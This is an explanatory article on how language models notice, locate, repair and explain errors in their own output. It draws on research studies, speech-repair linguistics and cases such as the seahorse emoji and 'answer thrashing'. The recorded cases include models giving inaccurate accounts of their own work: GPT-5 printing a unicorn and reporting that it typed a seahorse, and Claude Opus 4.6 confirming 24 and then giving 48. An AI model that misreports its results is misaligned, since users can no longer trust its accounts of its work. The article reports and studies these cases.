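# When language models comment on their own failed attempts

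## What it means for a model to comment on its own attempt

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Sometimes a model comments on what it has just written. It may give an answer, write that the answer is wrong, and answer again, all before the user replies. Researchers disagree about what causes these comments. They could come from some check of the answer, or they could be phrasing the model learned in training.

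Here is an invented example. A user asks for a haiku about rain, which should have lines of five, seven and five syllables. The model writes:

> Rain on the tin roof,
> the gutter hums an old song,
> the cat sleeps through it all.

The last line has six syllables, and the model immediately continues: "Wait, that last line has six syllables, not five. I ran 'through it' together when I counted. It should be: the cat sleeps through it." The new line has five syllables.

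An *attempt* is one stretch of output in which the model tries to do the task. This response contains two, separated by *meta-commentary*, which is text in a response about the response itself. Here, the meta-commentary is about the attempt the model has just made. "Wait" is a *correction marker*, a word or phrase that opens a correction. "Actually" and "hold on" are often correction markers too.

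### Why the mistake stays on the page

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the tokens so far and computes a long series of intermediate numbers (its *activations*), which end in a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, give the standard formula for a text of n tokens:

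p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In words, the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

The *context* is the sequence of tokens so far. It starts with the user's request and grows with every token the model writes. By the time the model writes "Wait", the context includes the model's own six-syllable line, so the model can react to a mistake it just made.

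The model can't take the mistake back, though, because nothing in the procedure deletes a token. A person would press backspace, and the reader would never see the mistake. The random pick can even cause the mistake. After "the cat sleeps through it", the model may have given most of the probability to ending the poem, and the software drew "all" anyway. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* that a model has to deal with such slips mainly by writing more tokens.

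Samanta and colleagues built a separate program that can delete part of a model's reasoning. The model writes its reasoning one step at a time, then identifies the first step that went wrong. The program cuts the text back to the step before, and the model continues from there. Without such a program, the wrong step stays in the text, and the model can only withdraw it by writing that it no longer counts.

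Many recent models also write out their working at length before they answer. Products often hide this *reasoning trace* or show only a summary. If the model had tried out its endings in the trace, the user might have seen a correct haiku and no comment. When "wait" appears in the visible answer rather than the trace, a wrong attempt has already reached the reader.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. People wrote most of that text, and some of them write "wait, no" and correct themselves. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant by training it on example answers and rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate well. Either stage could teach a model to write "wait" after a mistake.

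### The four parts of a comment

A comment on a failed attempt can do up to four things:

- *noticing*: it says that something is wrong ("Wait");
- *locating*: it says where ("that last line has six syllables");
- *repairing*: it gives what is right ("the cat sleeps through it");
- *explaining*: it says why the attempt went wrong ("I ran 'through it' together when I counted").

These names describe the function of the words in the text. Writing "wait, that's wrong" after a mistake counts as noticing the mistake, even if no process inside the model checked for one.

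A comment can get one part right and another wrong. Any of these could have followed the same haiku:

| Comment | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, this isn't a haiku yet. The second line is too long." | noticing | locating (the second line has its seven syllables) |
| "The last line has six syllables. It should be: the cat sleeps through the rain." | noticing, locating | repairing (the new line has six as well) |
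| "That's a correct haiku. Another ending you could use: the cat sleeps through it." | repairing | noticing |
| "I wrote by ear and never counted, so the first line came out short. It should be: rain on the old tin roof." | noticing, and explaining if the reason is true | locating and repairing (the first line had five syllables and now has six) |

A comment that locates a fault also claims that the fault exists, so it can't be right unless that claim is right too. The model's explanation of the fault is the hardest part to check. If a model explains a wrong syllable count by saying it "wrote by ear", anyone can count the syllables, but the text doesn't show whether the model really wrote that way.

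Experiments show the same splits. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested agents, which are models that act through software tools. In one set of tasks, the agent served a simulated customer of a bank or phone company, taking over just after an error, usually another model's, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. When given a repair plan, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the error in 61% of its runs and corrected it in none. The plan described the error and told the agent to explain it, so the 61% is weak evidence that the model could notice errors itself. But the result does show that the model could report an error and still leave it in place, even with instructions for the repair.

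Knowing where the error was did not help much either. Across all twelve models, 9 of 455 runs on these tasks corrected the error without help, 14 did when the researchers named the faulty action, and 54 did with the plan. This seems to conflict with *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023), which reported that models were poor at locating a logical mistake but did better on five reasoning tasks once they were given its location. The setups probably account for much of the difference. Tyen and colleagues had the model go back to the mistake and continue from there, which, as Samanta and colleagues remark, takes no more skill than solving the problem in the first place. The agents in *SecondChance* had to undo something that had already happened.

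A model can also notice an error without locating it. The program that Samanta and colleagues built has a separate exit for runs in which the check reports an error but the model looks for the faulty step and finds none.

A model can also correct a wrong solution without recognising that it is wrong, as Li (2026) reports in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. Li collected wrong solutions to school maths problems from three older models and asked each model, in separate requests, to judge whether the solution was correct and to check it and correct any errors. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong (10%) but corrected 43 of them (29%). GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of 168 (82%) and corrected 45 (27%). A model can reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without identifying the error in the old solution.

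The study is small, and its recognition figures are *hit rates*, the share of wrong attempts that a model flags as wrong. Li did not measure the *false-alarm rate*, the share of right attempts that a model flags as wrong. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%, so GPT-3.5's 82% may partly reflect a general tendency to call solutions wrong.

### What counts as explicit self-correction

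With the haiku, the model made an *explicit self-correction*, meaning that it said its attempt was wrong and tried again in the same response, unprompted. This counts as a self-correction even if the new attempt fails. Models trying to produce a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, may correct themselves several times without succeeding.

In a *silent correction*, the model reaches the right answer without writing that an earlier step was wrong. For example, it might write that three tickets at £12 cost £46, then add a £4 fee to £36 on the next line and get £40. The total is right, but nothing in the text marks the £46 as a mistake.

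Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, provoked both behaviours. They took correct worked solutions to maths word problems, changed a number, and had the model that wrote each solution continue from the altered text. Such a change is a *planted error*, a mistake that experimenters insert into text the model then treats as its own. The researchers labelled the continuations by hand because they could not get a language model to do it accurately. They call an explicit recovery "faithful" and a silent one "unfaithful", since in a silent recovery the written reasoning no longer supports the answer.

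All three models in the main comparison recovered more often when the planted number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1, but their comments on the error changed in different ways. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more explicit recoveries and fewer silent ones, while Claude 3 Opus made many more silent recoveries and slightly fewer explicit ones. These models are old and the mistakes were artificial, but anyone scoring the answers only by whether the final result was right would have missed this difference. Silver and colleagues also planted errors and saw both kinds of recovery, but their grader looked only at the final answer, so their recovery rates combine the two.

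In *prompted review*, someone asks the model in a later turn to check its earlier answer. Li's prompt was "Please verify your previous solution and correct any errors." Much of the literature on "self-correction" is about prompted review. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, a news overview in Communications of the ACM, uses the term even more broadly, for improvements made during training, while the model is answering, or afterwards. It also describes self-refinement, in which a model assesses and improves its own answer over a set number of rounds.

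Asking a model to review its answer gives it a reason to suspect an error. A model that follows this hint too readily will turn right answers into wrong ones, and Tyen and colleagues note that attempts at self-correction often do this. Results on prompted review are therefore weak evidence about what a model does unasked.

Some remarks resemble self-correction but aren't. When a model writes "Here is your haiku" or "I hope you like it", it comments on its response without judging it to be wrong. When it hedges ("I may have miscounted the syllables"), it says only that the attempt could be wrong. When it refuses ("I can't write poetry"), there is no attempt for it to comment on.

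Researchers can find stock hedges and refusals with a word list. *Knowing When to Critique* (2025) used one that included "as an AI" and "it is important to note". Corrections are harder to find this way. "Wait" may start a correction, or it may be part of advice to wait for the rain to stop. One of the explicit corrections that Silver and colleagues quote begins "However, the problem states that the discount is 30%, not 50%" and contains neither "wait" nor "mistake".

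### Terms from the study of human speech

Linguists had a vocabulary for self-correction decades before chatbots existed. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed 959 self-repairs by Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots. His standard example is "Go from left again to, uh..., from pink again to blue". The faulty stretch, "left", is the *reparandum*. The speaker says three more syllables before stopping. The *editing phase* follows, a hesitation that may contain an *editing term*, here "uh". The *repair* proper starts at "from pink".

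In the haiku, the reparandum is "all", the editing phase runs from "Wait" to "counted", and the repair is the new last line. The model's editing phase is much longer than is usual in speech. Levelt's speakers mostly used "uh" or a short word such as "no" or "sorry", and in 42% of repairs they used no editing term.

Speakers can also mark a correction by tone of voice, which is the subject of *Prosodic marking in speech repair* (Levelt and Cutler, 1983). Levelt and Cutler write that a speaker has to make clear that the original utterance was faulty, where it was faulty, and how to correct it. Their list covers noticing, locating and repairing the error, but not explaining it. A model that answers in text can't use tone of voice, so it has to do all of this in writing.

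Speakers sometimes make a repair when there was no error. In 30% of Levelt's cases, the first wording was correct and the speaker replaced it with something more fitting. In another 25%, the speaker hesitated or repeated a word but changed nothing. Some repairs were themselves wrong. Speakers also let roughly half of their errors go unrepaired.

Emanuel Schegloff and colleagues proposed another scheme in 1977, which sorts repairs by who starts them and who carries them out. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) summarises it. Under this scheme, explicit self-correction is self-initiated self-repair, while prompted review is other-initiated self-repair, because someone else raises the problem and the original speaker fixes it.

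The comparison between speakers and models justifies using the same vocabulary for both, because neither can unsay a word and both have to mark a correction for whoever is listening. It does not show that a model checks its words against what it meant to say. Levelt thought speakers probably catch their errors this way, though he called the evidence far from decisive.

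## Understanding or likely words: what each view predicts

When a model writes "Wait, that last line has six syllables", those words may have been likely because the model evaluated the line, or because of a habit of phrasing that has little to do with it. The dispute between these two explanations grew out of an older dispute about whether language models understand anything.

### The argument from likely words

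The deflationary argument, which treats the comment as mere imitation, runs like this:

1. A language model draws every token from a probability distribution that it learned from text.
2. People's texts contain mistakes followed by corrections.
3. "Wait, that's wrong" is therefore a likely continuation after a mistake.
4. A model that writes it therefore shows no understanding of the mistake.

The list combines claims from several authors. The best-known source is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". They call such a system a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance).

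They also argue that the training data contain only the form of language and that a model has no intention to communicate anything. In their view, readers supply the meaning, because people tend to take fluent text for someone's message. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues similarly that more recent models have no beliefs or attitudes and only model which sequences of tokens are likely.

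Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, instead describe a chat assistant as continuing the conversation the way its character would, drawing on the huge stock of characters in its training text. With such a system, they write, "it is role-play all the way down". On this account, the model writes "wait, I miscounted" because that is something a careful helper would say.

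Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. The model claims to have thought of an object, answers the questions and then reveals the object. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers, because it never settled on one. They wrote mainly about models before post-training and left open how well the idea applies to models after it.

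### Why the conclusion does not follow

The first three steps are close to true, though post-training also changes which continuations are likely. The fourth is the problem, because everything a model writes is a likely continuation, including "Paris" after "The capital of France is". If being likely ruled out understanding, it would do so whatever the model wrote, and there would be no need to examine its corrections.

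The important question is why the continuation was likely. After the haiku about rain, "Wait" might have a high probability because the last line has six syllables, or because people who write haiku in chat forums often stop to recount. The model draws the word from a distribution in both cases.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the faulty step the "Redescription Fallacy". A critic describes a system in simple terms and concludes that it can't have some more interesting ability. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony, because it is only a set of hammers striking strings. The critic would also have to show that a system of that kind can't have the ability.

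In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for explaining an ability away. The sceptic's explanation must be incompatible with the one it replaces, and it must be better. "It only predicts the next token" often fails the first condition. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is a small arithmetic task, so a model could be predicting and calculating at once. The explanation also fits any output, so it is useless for working out what a model will do next.

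When a model reports that it feels sad, the many such reports in its training text plausibly explain the words completely, so we don't need to suppose that it feels anything. Comments on its own failed attempts can be an exception. The training text can explain why a model knows the phrase "that line has six syllables". But if the phrase regularly follows lines with the wrong number of syllables and not lines with the right number, its frequency in human writing doesn't explain the pattern, so something in the model must differ between the two cases.

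Some authors who have been read as deflationists hold a milder view. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, criticised Shanahan for reducing models to next-token prediction. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, replied that he does not hold that view. He is concerned with how words are used, and holds that "belief" applies first of all to creatures that can go and find out, for example by looking into a pot to see whether it is full. He thinks people can use the word with less caution as systems gain cameras, tools and bodies.

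The word "understanding" causes a similar problem. In her slides, Bender (2024) repeats a definition from her work with Alexander Koller, in which meaning is a relationship between linguistic form and something outside language. The model that wrote that three tickets at £12 cost £46 could detect the mistake from the text alone, without any link to real tickets or money. A model could therefore check its sums without understanding them in Bender's sense, and it is easier to test whether it checks them.

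### When style sets off the phrase

A better deflationary argument concerns the comment's causes rather than its probability. On this view, the text's genre and surface features trigger the comment, and no process compares the attempt with what the task required. Possible triggers include a chatty style of working, a long calculation, a task known for errors (such as counting letters), or a user who sounds doubtful. A model can pick up all of these without registering whether its answer is right.

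Some evidence suggests that "wait" is part of a conversational writing style. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) divided the tokens in models' reasoning into those that accompany an apparent "aha" and the rest, then compared how often each token occurred in the two groups. Words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" were typical of the first group, while more formal, logical expressions were typical of the second. A model could still write conversationally because it is checking its work. *Oops, Wait* (2026) cites a finding that removing "wait"-like tokens can make reasoning more efficient in some settings, which suggests that at least some of them contributed little.

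In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to the term "reasoning trace". They argue that it suggests human-like steps and a view into the model's thinking, and that this leads to poor research. On their view, it would be a mistake to read each "wait" in a trace as a moment of doubt.

Surface cues can override content in other tasks. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the son, saying "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving this answer after people changed the riddle so that the mother died instead, and the story's familiar form seems to have been enough to prompt it.

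People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" and don't notice that the story is about Noah. This doesn't show that they can't check a question. Likewise, one misplaced "wait" doesn't prove that a model never checks its work, because that would take a pattern over many attempts.

### When an evaluation causes the comment

On the opposing view, the model computes something that depends on whether the attempt is right, and the result raises or lowers the probability of "wait". "Evaluation" here means only this computation, which doesn't require awareness or a separate part of the model built for it.

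Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, defend a functional notion of understanding, under which a model's comments on its failed attempts would be some evidence of understanding. They note that training a model to predict the next token leaves largely open how it does so. Training produces some shallow mechanisms, such as memorised passages and word statistics, and others that represent people, places or rules in a form the model can reuse.

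One of their examples is a pattern in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers had tested it in three ways:

- It was active when the text or an image concerned the bridge, in whatever language or wording (*sensitivity*).
- It reached its strongest values only for that bridge (*specificity*).
- When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge (*causal role*).

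An internal signal for "this attempt is wrong" would have to pass similar tests. It should be active after wrong attempts but not after right ones, and changing it should change what the model writes about the attempt.

Beckmann and Queloz also stress that shallow and deeper mechanisms exist side by side in one model, and that the useful question is which of them performs a given task. The explanation may therefore differ from one correction to the next. Even within one response, a model could write one "wait" after an evaluation and another because the word is likely at that point.

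Some cases fall between the two views. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, mention research on small models that caught arithmetic errors by matching digits in the text. This does check the attempt, since the result depends on what the model wrote. But it could catch a miscopied total and miss a wrong sum repeated consistently.

The role-play account is also compatible with a model evaluating its own attempt. Shanahan and colleagues say that a model playing a knowledgeable assistant stays in character best by answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Similarly, a model would have to find actual mistakes to play a careful proofreader convincingly for long.

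### How a model can reject its own likeliest answer

One objection to the evaluation view is that it is unclear how a model could give an answer the highest probability and then call the same answer wrong a moment later.

Part of the reply is that an answer can be the likeliest one without being likely. Suppose that someone asks a model how many syllables there are in "the cat sleeps through it all", and that it gives these probabilities to three possible answers:

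| Answer | Probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "five" | 0.40 | no |
| "six" | 0.35 | yes |
| "6" | 0.25 | yes |

Under *greedy decoding*, in which the software always takes the likeliest token, the model writes "five". The right number had more probability in total, 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, but this was split between two ways of writing it, while the wrong answer had only one wording. If the model then wrote "Wait, it's six", it would be changing its answer to the number that already had most of the probability.

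These figures are invented and show only that such a reversal is possible. The procedure for picking tokens doesn't treat "six" and "6" as the same answer, so something else has to. After writing "five", the model computes new probabilities from a text that now includes that answer, rather than looking up the old ones.

The other part of the reply is that judging a finished answer is a different computation from producing one. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 391, but they can quickly check that 17 × 23 = 391. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person may fail to recall a name and still recognise that the one they came up with is wrong. A model choosing the first word of an answer has only the question to go on. Once the answer is complete, the model can process the question and answer together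 and detect whether they fit.

The researchers saw this effect in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. It answered 7,227 trivia questions with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so random sampling could not have caused its mistakes. They then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct and let it answer again. The share of correct answers rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The gain was modest, and the model was prompted to review its answers, but it did replace some that were built from its own most likely tokens.

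Kumaran and colleagues go further and argue that the probabilities behind an answer give a model no basis for detecting an error, since they are by definition highest for the answer it chose. The toy case suggests that this is too strong, because a top probability of 0.40 is a sign that the answer may be wrong. Their case for a separate evaluation depends more on their measurements inside the model than on this argument from definition.

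Even if a model comments on an attempt using a different computation from the one that produced it, that computation may not be more reliable. The same trained model produces both the attempt and the comment, so a false claim in its training data can cause errors in both.

### Four tests

Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, complains that many sceptics never say what evidence would change their minds. He asks for a criterion that someone could actually test, that would also count if a human or an animal met it, and that the sceptic fixes before the results arrive. People who believe in an evaluation owe the same. For comments on failed attempts, the two views differ on four points:

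| Question | If style or surface cues trigger the comment | If an evaluation causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it appear after errors and stay away when there are none? | It follows the cues, whether or not there is an error | It is more common after wrong attempts, even when the cues are the same |
| Does it name the right fault? | It is vague, or right only as often as a guess | It is right more often than a guess |
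| Does it lead to a better attempt? | The new attempt is no better than a fresh try | Revisions fix more errors than they introduce |
| Does it depend on an internal signal about the error? | Changing such a signal makes no difference | Changing it adds or removes the comment |

The comparison with guessing matters for the second test because a model that always blames the last line of a three-line haiku will sometimes be right. Lucky guesses are rarer in tasks with more places to go wrong. Shanahan and colleagues also suggest regenerating a reply many times to spot invention. If the model names a different fault each time, it is probably making the faults up. Consistent answers don't rule out invention, because a model could blame the last line every time out of habit.

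The toy case shows why a good second attempt proves little in the third test. If the model wrote "five" and then drew again at random from the same three answers, it would be right 60% of the time without evaluating anything.

For the fourth test, researchers have to change a signal inside the model and see whether the comment changes with it. Reading the signal is not enough because, as Beckmann and Queloz point out, a model that predicts text well will inevitably contain internal quantities that correlate with whatever produced the text. Some of these may correlate with errors without helping to produce the comment.

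A comment that passed all four tests would be hard to attribute to style. Bender could still deny that the model understands, because none of the tests checks for an intention to communicate or a link to the world outside the text.

### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

The first test needs both the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F). Suppose that two models each make 100 wrong attempts and 100 right ones:

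| | Wrong attempts flagged | Right attempts flagged | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| Model B | 95 | 90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

Model B catches more errors, but only because it flags nearly everything. The last column, *d′* (pronounced "d prime"), measures how well a model tells wrong attempts from right ones, separately from how readily it flags either:

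d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For model A, z(0.70) = 0.524 and z(0.20) = −0.842, so d′ = 0.524 + 0.842 = 1.37. A model that flags right and wrong attempts equally often has a d′ of 0, whether it flags 5% of them or 95%. d′ is only a convenient summary, because the formula assumes that the evidence for an error follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong attempts.

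The two rates also decide whether revising is worthwhile. Suppose a model answers by drawing at random from the three answers in the toy case, so that it is right 60% of the time, and draws again whenever it has flagged its answer. It turns 0.40 × H × 0.60 of all its answers from wrong to right, and 0.60 × F × 0.40 from right to wrong. Its final accuracy is therefore

0.60 + 0.24 × (H − F)

Accuracy rises to 72% with model A's rates but only to about 61% with model B's. A model that wrote "wait" after every answer would stay at 60%, because the comment improves accuracy only to the extent that it is more common after wrong answers than after right ones.

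Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma to verify its own trivia answers. It accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones, which gives a hit rate of 32% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. They report a d′ of 1.67, though these rounded percentages yield 1.59. Gemma accepted most of its wrong answers, but most of the answers it rejected were wrong.

Even a d′ of that size doesn't prove that a model evaluates its answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 hard questions wrong and 20 of 100 easy ones wrong. If it flags every answer to a hard question and no answer to an easy one, it flags 80 of its 100 wrong answers and 20 of its 100 right ones. That gives a d′ of 1.68, even though the model used only a cue in the question. Experimenters can rule this out by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question.

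Kumaran and colleagues did something close to this when they had Gemma judge wrong answers that it had not written. Gemma was better at telling these substitutes from right answers when they were less plausible, with a d′ of 2.57 for the most plausible substitutes and 5.08 for unrelated ones. The difficulty of the question can't explain this difference, because the difference depends on the answer. But Gemma may be able to reject an unrelated answer from surface features alone, such as when a question about a year is answered with a city, so the result for plausible substitutes is better evidence that Gemma used what it knew.

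## Recorded cases: the seahorse emoji and answer thrashing

There is no seahorse emoji, although many people remember one. According to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), a user of X posted a screenshot on 6 September 2025 of ChatGPT struggling with a question about the emoji, and others put the same question to other chatbots. Their screenshots became the best-known examples of language models commenting on their own failed attempts. Other examples come from training transcripts at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which its models worked out the right answer but kept writing a different one.

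### A typical seahorse transcript

SeahorseBench, a website that collects models' answers to questions about the seahorse emoji, includes an answer from the open-weight model Kimi K2. Kimi wrote that the emoji exists and produced a unicorn. It then wrote "Wait, no", identified the emoji as a unicorn, and promised the actual seahorse, but produced a horse. It rejected the horse too, then produced it twice more before writing that there is no official seahorse emoji.

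Some models never comment on their failed attempts. On the same site, the small model Qwen2.5 7B gave a dinosaur emoji and called it one of the fish emoji. In Opper's *type the seahorse emoji and then answer yes if you did it*, a poll of four model instances, one instance of GPT-5 printed a unicorn and reported success. Another instance of GPT-5 correctly said that it had not typed a seahorse.

These failures, which the model doesn't comment on, are less entertaining than a long string of corrections, so people have less reason to share them. The screenshots in circulation therefore can't show how often a model detects that it has printed the wrong emoji.

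The seahorse cases can't show a false-alarm rate, because there is no seahorse emoji and so no attempt can be right. Testing whether the comments depend on errors would require asking the same models for emoji that do exist, such as the octopus, and counting how often they reject a correct one.

### Why a fish comes out

*llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes the AI researcher Theia Vogel, who suggests two possible reasons why models expect a seahorse emoji to exist. Many people in the training text may believe the emoji exists, or both people and models may infer it from the many other sea animals that have one. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

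This explains why models wrongly answer "yes", but not why they then produce a fish. In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), Theia Vogel investigated the loop with the *logit lens*. A model processes text in a stack of *layers*, each of which adjusts the activations from the layer before. After the last layer, an *output layer* gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. The logit lens applies the output layer to the activations of earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. The results show which tokens each layer's activations most resemble, so a researcher can see how an answer develops from layer to layer.

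Vogel's explanation runs as follows:

1. The model's layers build up activations that stand for "seahorse" and "emoji" together.
2. For an emoji that exists, some token or short series of tokens would match those activations. For the seahorse, nothing does.
3. The output layer can only score tokens that exist, so a near match such as a fish comes out.
4. The fish joins the context. Only then can the model process it as a fish and write that it isn't a seahorse.

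Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) gives more detail on the second and third steps, in wording that it credits to Brian Huang. To write "hello", the model has to produce activations close to the list of numbers that the output layer holds for "hello". For the seahorse, it effectively adds the numbers for "seahorse" to those for "emoji". The output layer then compares the sum with its entry for each token by taking a *dot product*, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

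score(t) = h₁u₁ + h₂u₂ + … + hₙuₙ

Here h is the model's final activations, and u is the output layer's entry for token t. The probability of token t is e^score(t) divided by the sum of e^score over all tokens.

An invented example with three numbers instead of thousands shows the effect. Suppose that the numbers stand for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", that the model's activations are (1, 1, 1), and that it can choose between three emoji, each a single token:

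| Emoji | sea | horse | emoji | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tropical fish | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 37% |
| horse | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 33% |
| octopus | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 30% |

A seahorse emoji with the entry (1, 1, 1) would score 3 and get 47% of the probability. Without it, the three near matches share all of the probability. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the model outputs an emoji even when none fits well. The close scores would also explain why the animal varies from one try to the next.

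The fourth step holds because, once the model has chosen a token, no later layer compares it with the activations that led to it. This resembles the difference between recall and recognition that Kumaran and colleagues describe, except that recall could not have produced a seahorse emoji because none exists.

### Habit or mismatch?

Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* quotes a different explanation from a writer named van der Meulen. It begins in much the same way, with the model drifting towards sea life and picking a tropical fish. But van der Meulen attributes the comment that follows to people's habit of making a statement and then correcting it, which makes a correction the most likely continuation after the fish.

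This repeats the argument from likely words, which doesn't explain why a correction is likely at this point. The comments also depend on what the model has just printed. Kimi wrote "unicorn" after the unicorn emoji and "horse" after the horse emoji, so it wasn't just repeating a fixed phrase.

That is still modest evidence that the model evaluated its output, since naming a visible emoji is easy. A model that habitually rejected whatever it printed in answer to this question would produce the same comments. Newer models may also have been trained on the seahorse transcripts, so they could have learned the whole routine as a joke.

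### Why the model tries again

When the model rejects the unicorn, it withdraws one wrong answer but not the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists. It then writes "the actual seahorse emoji is:", which again needs to be followed by an emoji that doesn't exist, and it outputs another near match.

The loop can end with the model withdrawing its claim that the emoji exists, as Kimi did. Each failed attempt stays in the context, and the accumulated wrong animals may make the model more likely to write "there is no seahorse emoji", though the transcripts don't prove that this is the cause. In another run on SeahorseBench, the model kept offering a dolphin, wrote "I'm repeating" and "I'm stuck", and then offered the dolphin again, even though it had described the loop accurately.

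A model can also stop trying to print the seahorse emoji without giving up the claim that there is one. In Opper's *is there a seahorse emoji and if so show it*, Mistral Large printed a shark, an octopus and a blowfish and correctly called each one wrong. It still concluded that the emoji exists, and suggested that "design variations" might make it hard to recognise. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly in the same poll.

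In another poll, Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji*, all six models voted "Yes", including Claude Opus 4.5, a later model than the Claude Opus 4 that answered correctly. Opus 4.5's response displayed a squid, identified it as a squid and concluded that there was probably no seahorse emoji, but its recorded vote remained "Yes". These polls have only one answer per model, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they show that a response can include a correct comment and still give the wrong answer.

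### Doom looping over a missing fact

Vogel calls the seahorse episodes "doom loops". In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use "doom looping" slightly differently, for a model repeatedly correcting itself about a fact that exists but that it can't recall. They studied Google's four Gemma 4 models, which often get stuck when asked for long factual lists, such as every episode of a television series.

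Many of the failures involve no self-correction. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41. In other runs, the larger models repeated a phrase that included a correction, such as "S1E6: The Detail ... no.", until they reached the length limit. The first "no" may have come from an evaluation of the title, but copying is enough to explain the "no" by the hundredth repetition.

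The researchers tried to stop the loops by editing the models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model computes its activations. In one model, they switched off three of 430,080 *neurons*, small units inside the layers. In another, they reversed the effect of one neuron and amplified a second. They chose the edits using one set of prompts and random seeds and tested them on another, though four of the six test prompts were rewordings of earlier ones. The number of answers with detected loops fell from 46 to 12 out of 384.

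The edits did not add to the models' knowledge. In three of the four models, the share of requested items that appeared in the answers hardly changed, going from 90.8% to 91.1% in the 31B model, for example. The smallest model looped less but also left out more items, with its share falling from 79.5% to 69.5%.

When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed answers of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger models often doom-looped on difficult questions. One run of the 31B model spent thousands of tokens on the title of a single episode of *The Wire*. It proposed "The Detail" for episode six of the first season, wrote "no" and "I am looping", and said it would list the titles correctly. It was right to reject "The Detail", which is the second episode, but it couldn't find the correct title.

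At these lengths, the edits mostly replaced word-for-word repetition with rephrased self-correction. In some runs, the model kept writing variations on "I must be hallucinating" and "Let me start over", which the loop detector didn't count because the wording changed. The researchers think the likely cause is a missing fact, which suppressing repetition can't supply, but they did not establish this.

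They also tried switching off parts of the 26B model that seemed to be involved in self-correction. This removed some late loops but caused failures on prompts that had previously gone well. The researchers suggest that the same parts also help with checking in general. If so, the looping corrections use parts of the model that are useful elsewhere, which would weaken the view that the corrections are mere style. But this was one exploratory test, and switching off parts of a model can cause failures for many reasons.

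### The triangle whose area was 24

In *answer thrashing*, the model has the right answer but writes a different one. This is stranger than the seahorse and episode cases, in which the model had no right answer to give. The term comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the company's pre-release tests of the model. The card describes thrashing as swinging between two candidate answers, and includes excerpts from one case that are detailed enough to follow.

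Opus 4.6 was asked to find the area of a triangle and reduced the problem to −½S = −12, where S is the area. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24, but the model wrote S = 48, put a tick beside it and remarked that it was interesting to be getting 48. It then multiplied correctly, confirmed that S = 24, and on the next line gave the final answer as 48 cm².

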